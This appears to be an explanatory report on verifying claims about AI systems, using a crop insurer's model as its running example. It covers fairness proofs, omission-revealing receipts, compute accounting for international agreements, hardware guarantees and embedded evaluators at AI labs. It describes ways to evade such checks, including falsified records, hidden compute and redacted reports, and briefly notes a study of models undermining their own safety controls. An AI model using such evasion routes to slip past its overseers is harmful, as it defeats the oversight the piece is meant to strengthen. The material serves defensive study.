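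The sample can be fairly small because hiding unfair treatment requires falsifying many records. To change the measured difference by 1 percentage point, the insurer would have to falsify at least 0.5% of the records in one group. With v claims sampled from each group, its chance of escaping detection is at most (1 − 0.005)ᵛ. Sampling 919 claims from each group lowers this limit to 1%. Franzese and colleagues checked 3,800 from each group, which lowers it to about five in a billion.

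The audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop with a very simple type of model, and a larger model would make it slower. Customers waited only about a quarter of a second for an answer, because the slow proofs came later.

Luck and colleagues count OATH among the three resistant schemes because the provider doesn't choose its customers' requests. This reason is convincing, although the assessment isn't fully independent, since Olive Franzese-McLaughlin is a lead author of both papers.

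That reason depends on three assumptions that Franzese and colleagues state openly: the provider can't create fake customers, nobody colludes, and customers tell the truth about themselves. An insurer that could invent small orchards could approve their claims and make the difference disappear. To keep customers truthful, Franzese and colleagues rely on outside safeguards, such as the legal penalties for lying on a loan application. A farmer who blamed frost for diseased blossom would face similar penalties only if somebody found out.

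The audit also comes too late to prevent unfair decisions, although the insurer could still reopen the claims. Testing the model on fresh cases before the season and checking real claims during it would therefore work well together.

### Checking fairness without test cases

The method in *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses no test cases. The provider calculates an upper limit on the difference between two groups, using the model's weights and a few statistics about the people it will be used to judge. The provider then proves in zero knowledge that the calculation was done correctly.

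The simplest version is for logistic regression, a model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. With a single input, the limit is

difference in average score ≤ ¼ × |w × d| + ½ × |w| × s

Here w is the weight, d is the difference between the two groups' averages, and s is the furthest anyone is from their own group's average. Suppose the input is the night's lowest temperature and the weight is 0.2. If small orchards are 1 °C colder on average, and no orchard is more than 2 °C from its group's average, the limit is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. The real difference may be much smaller than this limit, so a fair model can get a poor certificate.

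For larger networks, Zhang and colleagues apply a similar calculation to each layer in turn. Their proof for a network with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds to produce, because they didn't have to prove the model's answers to individual cases. The method can't certify accuracy, and it covers only fully connected networks that make yes-or-no decisions, so it would need further work before it could handle M's photographs.

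The formula limits the difference in average scores, which can be much smaller than the difference in decisions. If every claim from a small orchard scored 0.49 and every claim from a large one scored 0.51, the averages would differ by only 0.02. But if the insurer approved claims that scored above 0.50, it would approve every claim from the large orchards and none from the small ones.

The provider has no test set to manipulate, but the verifier has to trust the statistics. Zhang and colleagues suggest using published census figures, which may be reliable but still describe the wrong people, because farmers who buy frost insurance may differ from farmers in general.

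If no suitable statistics exist, a third party can calculate them from its own secret data and prove that it did so correctly. Providers see only the statistics, so the third party can reuse the same data for many models instead of collecting new cases. However, the proof can't show that the data is true.

### When the provider supplies the data

Proving how a provider trained its model doesn't solve the problem either. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called ZKAudit. The provider commits to its training data and model weights, and proves that training on this data produced those weights. Anyone can then ask about the data or the model, such as whether the training set contains a particular copyrighted work, and the provider answers with a proof. An audit cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system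 and $108 for an image classifier.

ZKAudit would help the insurer show which claims it had used to train M. But Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list two major limitations. ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it does not protect against manipulated data. If the insurer trained M on false damage figures, it could still prove that it had used those figures, and the proof would not show that they were false.

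In *Verifiable Fairness*, Toreini, Mehrnezhad and Van Moorsel (2023) describe a service that calculates a model's fairness from encrypted data. For each test case, the provider encrypts the person's group, the correct answer and the model's answer. The service publishes the encrypted entries, and anyone can check the calculation. In a trial with 3,166 cases from an American health survey, the whole process took about 15 hours on a laptop.

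The provider supplies the correct answers in this design, and Toreini and colleagues acknowledge that it could change them to match the model's answers. M would then appear to make no mistakes in either group. They assume that providers will be honest, arguing that a company that volunteers for a fairness audit has reason to behave ethically. This argument is weak if the law requires the audit or customers expect a certificate. Their better suggestion is that the verifier could own the test data and supply the correct answers separately.

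### Who supplies the correct answers

Fresh cases only help if their answers are correct. If surveyors get 5% of the damage figures wrong, M's measured accuracy could be up to 5 percentage points too high or too low. A larger sample would reduce the error from chance but not the error from wrong answers. If the surveyors were trained on the insurer's manual, they might make the same mistakes as M, which would make M look more accurate than it is.

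The surveyors therefore shouldn't work for the insurer, or for the farmers, who would benefit if the audit made M's estimates look too low. They also shouldn't see M's estimate before they record their own. The auditor could send a second surveyor to 100 of the orchards, soon after the first visit and without the first surveyor's figures. If the two surveyors often disagreed by more than 10 points, the test couldn't support a claim that M's estimates are within 10 points of the truth.

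The auditor also has to decide which inputs to give M. If it uses only temperatures it has checked, it will learn how well M estimates damage from true data. If it uses whatever the stations sent, false readings will count against M. Suppose the Station 7 claim were one of the test cases, and a surveyor visited on 22 April and found disease instead of frost damage. M's estimate of 80% frost damage would count as an error, even though the estimate may have been reasonable given the data M received. The second test is more useful to a farmer or a reinsurer, because it measures how often the whole system pays the right amount.

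## Checking that nothing was left out of the record

Suppose M passes its accuracy test, and the insurer logs 9,700 decisions with a valid attestation for each. The insurer also gives the 300 most expensive claims to an employee, who rejects them by letter and logs nothing. Every signature, hash and attestation can still be verified, because each one concerns a decision in the log. An attestation from one machine doesn't rule out a second machine or a person handling other claims.

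Any statement that uses "every", "only" or "never" has this difficulty. The insurer can show that M decided claim 4,212 with evidence about that one decision, but to show that M decided every claim, it must also show that no other person or system decided any of them. "We never send farmers' photographs to another company" is even harder to prove, because a copy could leave by email, on a memory stick or through a tool that M calls.

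To notice a missing decision, the verifier needs evidence from people outside the insurer who know that the claim existed, most obviously the farmers.

### Signed receipts for farmers

The insurer could give every farmer a receipt that works like this:

1. As soon as the farmer submits a claim, the insurer's server returns a signed receipt with a hash of the claim, the time, and a promise to log a decision within 30 days.
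2. After 30 days, the farmer's app asks for an inclusion proof of the decision.
3. If the insurer can't supply one, the farmer gives the receipt to the regulator.

The insurer signed the receipt, so it can't later say that the claim never arrived. In Certificate Transparency, a log similarly promises to add a website's certificate within a fixed time. The insurer has to issue the receipt before it decides the claim. Otherwise it could reject the claim by letter without issuing a receipt, and many farmers wouldn't notice that the receipt was missing.

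Receipts let the regulator split the claim that M made every decision into two statements, that every receipt has a matching log entry and that every entry has evidence that M produced the decision. If the insurer leaves out the employee's 300 rejections, those farmers' receipts will have no matching entries. If it logs the rejections under M's name, it will have no genuine attestation or proof that M produced them.

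Most farmers won't bother to check. If a share c of them do, independently of one another, and the insurer leaves out k decisions, the chance that somebody finds at least one omission is 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ, the same formula as for random reruns. With 50 omissions and 5% of farmers checking, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

| Decisions left out | 1% of farmers check | 5% check | 20% check |
|---|---|---|---|
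| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | Over 99.99% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

Farmers' checks also give a rough estimate of how many decisions are missing. If 5% of farmers check and three find their decisions missing, the insurer has probably left out about 60.

The formula fails if the insurer can predict who will check. The insurer may know which farmers have never opened the app, and if it leaves out only their claims, the chance of detection is zero. Farmers who received too much money also have little reason to check. The app should therefore forward every receipt to the farmers' association, which can check them all.

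### Numbered claims and other people's records

The insurer could also number the receipts. If the log jumps from claim 4,211 to claim 4,213, the regulator can see the gap. If the insurer renumbers the later claims to close the gap, their numbers won't match the receipts. If the insurer gives two farmers the same number, the two signed receipts prove it. At the end of the season, the regulator can compare the last number in the log with the highest number on any receipt, which may reveal claims missing from the end.

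A counter inside the TEE that runs M would help reveal a different kind of omission. The insurer might run M on one claim five times, cropping the photographs differently each time, and log only the lowest estimate. If the TEE numbered every answer, four numbers would be missing from the log. This works only if restarting the machine doesn't reset the counter, and it doesn't detect runs on other machines.

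Some claims may never receive a number, for instance because an employee turns the farmer away by phone. Records that other organizations keep for their own purposes can help to find these and other omissions:

| Record | Who keeps it | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | The bank | Payouts that aren't in the log | Rejected claims |
| Requests for reinsurance money | The reinsurer | Claims that the insurer reported to the reinsurer but didn't log | Claims without reinsurance |
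| Calls and messages | The phone company | Farmers who contacted the insurer but have no claim in the log | What they talked about |
| Computing bill | The cloud company | More computing than the logged decisions needed | Work done elsewhere or by hand |

If the log lists 6,200 payouts and the bank sent 6,230, somebody approved 30 payments outside the log. The insurer could make this comparison easier by putting the log entry's number in each payment reference. But the comparison misses payments from any account the regulator doesn't know about, so the regulator also has to check that the list of the insurer's bank accounts is complete.

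The computing bill is useful even if the cloud company knows nothing about frost claims. If M needs about 20 seconds on a GPU for each claim, 9,700 claims take 54 hours. A bill for 90 hours would leave 36 hours unexplained, enough for almost 6,500 more decisions. The insurer may have spent that time on harmless tests, but it would have to show the regulator some evidence of them.

### Accounting for all the computing power

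Governments would face the same problem if they agreed to limit AI development and each suspected the other of running a secret project. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how states could verify rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Their framework starts from what each state declares and divides the task into four parts:

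| | What the verifier has to establish |
|---|---|
| Declared computing | The declared models and their outputs came about as the state says |
| | The declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety test |
| Undeclared computing | The declarations account for everything that known data centers did |
| | Nobody has hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips |

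Attestations, proofs, reruns and tests on fresh cases help check declared computing. For undeclared computing in known data centers, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks it. The data center then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

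For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose the operator declares work that used 6.9 million, and the verifier confirms it. If the agreement bans training runs of more than 1 million chip-hours, the remaining 300,000 chip-hours are too few for a banned run.

An operator could get around this calculation by spreading hidden work across several data centers or months. Four such data centers would have 1.2 million spare chip-hours between them, and so would one data center over four months. Scher and Thiergart expect improvements in distributed training to let many data centers work as one, so verifiers may have to monitor fairly small ones. The operator could also overstate how much computing a job needs. If it declares 1 million chip-hours for a job that efficient software could finish in 700,000, it can use the other 300,000 in secret. To catch this, the verifier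 has to estimate how fast the job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Better algorithms would also make it easier to hide training, because a model that needs 1 million chip-hours today might need half as many later.

Confirming the declared 6.9 million hours is difficult too. The verifier could rerun parts of the work, but neither state would send its models and code to the other's computers. They would need a data center that both trusted to keep secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

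### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six ways of checking, which they call layers. They argue that each could verify compliance on its own if states fully developed it, and that using several would make up for the weaknesses of each.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the chip's maker |
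| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declarations | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total use, and trusted computers rerun some of the declared work | Needs separate trusted computers and unsolved research |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
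| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent", but the ones that rely on staff can fail for the same reason. A state that told only 20 carefully chosen people about a secret project could defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower program. The staff's loyalty would not affect power meters, which is a good reason to use instruments as well as people.

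Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power. They suggest limiting it to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

### How much of this is ready

The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

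Scher and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion in November 2024. They judged that inspectors could start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. They considered most other methods years away, with a few exceptions, such as limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 might have fast connections to one another but a slower link to the outside, adequate for a chatbot's answers but too slow for the data that chips exchange when they train a model together. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to install and monitor it.

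The other exception is a version of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor attached to an AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips it connects to. An enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

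Aarne and Petrie (2025), who support FlexHEGs, acknowledge their limits in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They expect existing commercial security designs to be too weak for rival states. They also write that physical defenses are much harder to verify than software, so a state might fear a hidden flaw in an enclosure its rival designed. FlexHEGs couldn't monitor chips that don't have them, and a state could secretly make or stockpile such chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore want an international body to oversee production and keep a register of chips and data centers, while intelligence agencies look for violations.

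Aarne and Petrie's plan for inspecting new devices uses the same arithmetic as the farmers' receipts. If inspectors test one device in 1,000 at random, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one from a compromised batch of 1,000. For a batch of 100, the chance is only about 10%. A large secret training run would need many compromised devices, but Aarne and Petrie note that one might be enough to steal a powerful model.

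In *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 review of tools for overseeing models already in use, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and found that major providers already used the underlying technology for 15 of them. But those 15 are ready only if the organization running the model cooperates. Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against a state that runs the model and has the resources to deceive the verifier. The 15 are more promising for a crop insurer, which has far fewer resources and a regulator with legal powers.

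### What people on site can notice

An inspector who visits the insurer can ask an employee what happens to the claims M can't read, or notice a pile of rejection letters without claim numbers. This evidence is available even if the insurer recorded nothing.

The same reasoning lies behind a new kind of oversight at AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished model can miss dangers that arise earlier. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere it runs its models. Outsiders can't tell whether that coverage is complete by testing the model alone.

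In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. In a passage quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Amodei calls this the key step in verifying any commitment to slow AI development. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

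METR published its first results on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI.

METR's access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report that the public couldn't have found. In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though a figure above 2 also seemed plausible. A signature on the public version couldn't have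 shown what Anthropic had left out. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but they thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

### Who decides what the inspectors may publish

Companies give evaluators access partly because they can't publish everything. Anthropic explains that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets.

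OpenAI's program started a month after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The program has protocols for settling disputes, talking to employees and disclosing conflicts of interest, as well as a period for responsible disclosure around publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own safety controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms, which are for a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests.

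| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", according to Anthropic | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents, with more on request |
| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but free computing and workspace |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
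| Other limits on publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether the findings depended on it | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also emphasizes that Anthropic has no veto. This is valuable because Anthropic can't suppress an unwelcome conclusion, but readers may still be unable to judge whether the conclusion is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions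 about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Transluce can't publish results about internal models, which leaves a larger gap because outsiders have no other way to test those models. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may act on them, but customers and other governments won't see them. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

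Critics make the same point about the whole program. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the program and the choice of assessors, but says the program falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

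These limits matter more for finding omissions than for checking a known record. An evaluator with a list of 100 decisions can check them without talking to anyone, but often needs a chance remark or a message between colleagues to discover a decision missing from the list. Both are less likely when the company approves conversations in advance.

### Trusting the inspectors

An outsider can check a hash or a zero-knowledge proof years later without the insurer's permission. Relying on an inspector's report requires trusting the inspector, who also needs the company's permission to enter unless the law grants a right of access. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The criticism about access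 is more serious, because a different evaluator would face the same problem. Payment can create another conflict of interest. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

METR could make the inspectors' work easier to check by publishing a cryptographic commitment to its unredacted report. A court or regulator that later obtained the report could confirm that nobody had changed the redacted evidence since then.

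A regulator with a legal right to enter the insurer's offices could combine the two kinds of evidence. An inspector would pick 100 claims at random from the post room and the email server, rather than from the log, and ask for an inclusion proof for each. If 300 of the season's 10,000 claims were missing from the log, the inspector would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The visit should be unannounced, because an insurer with a day's warning could remove the letters as well.
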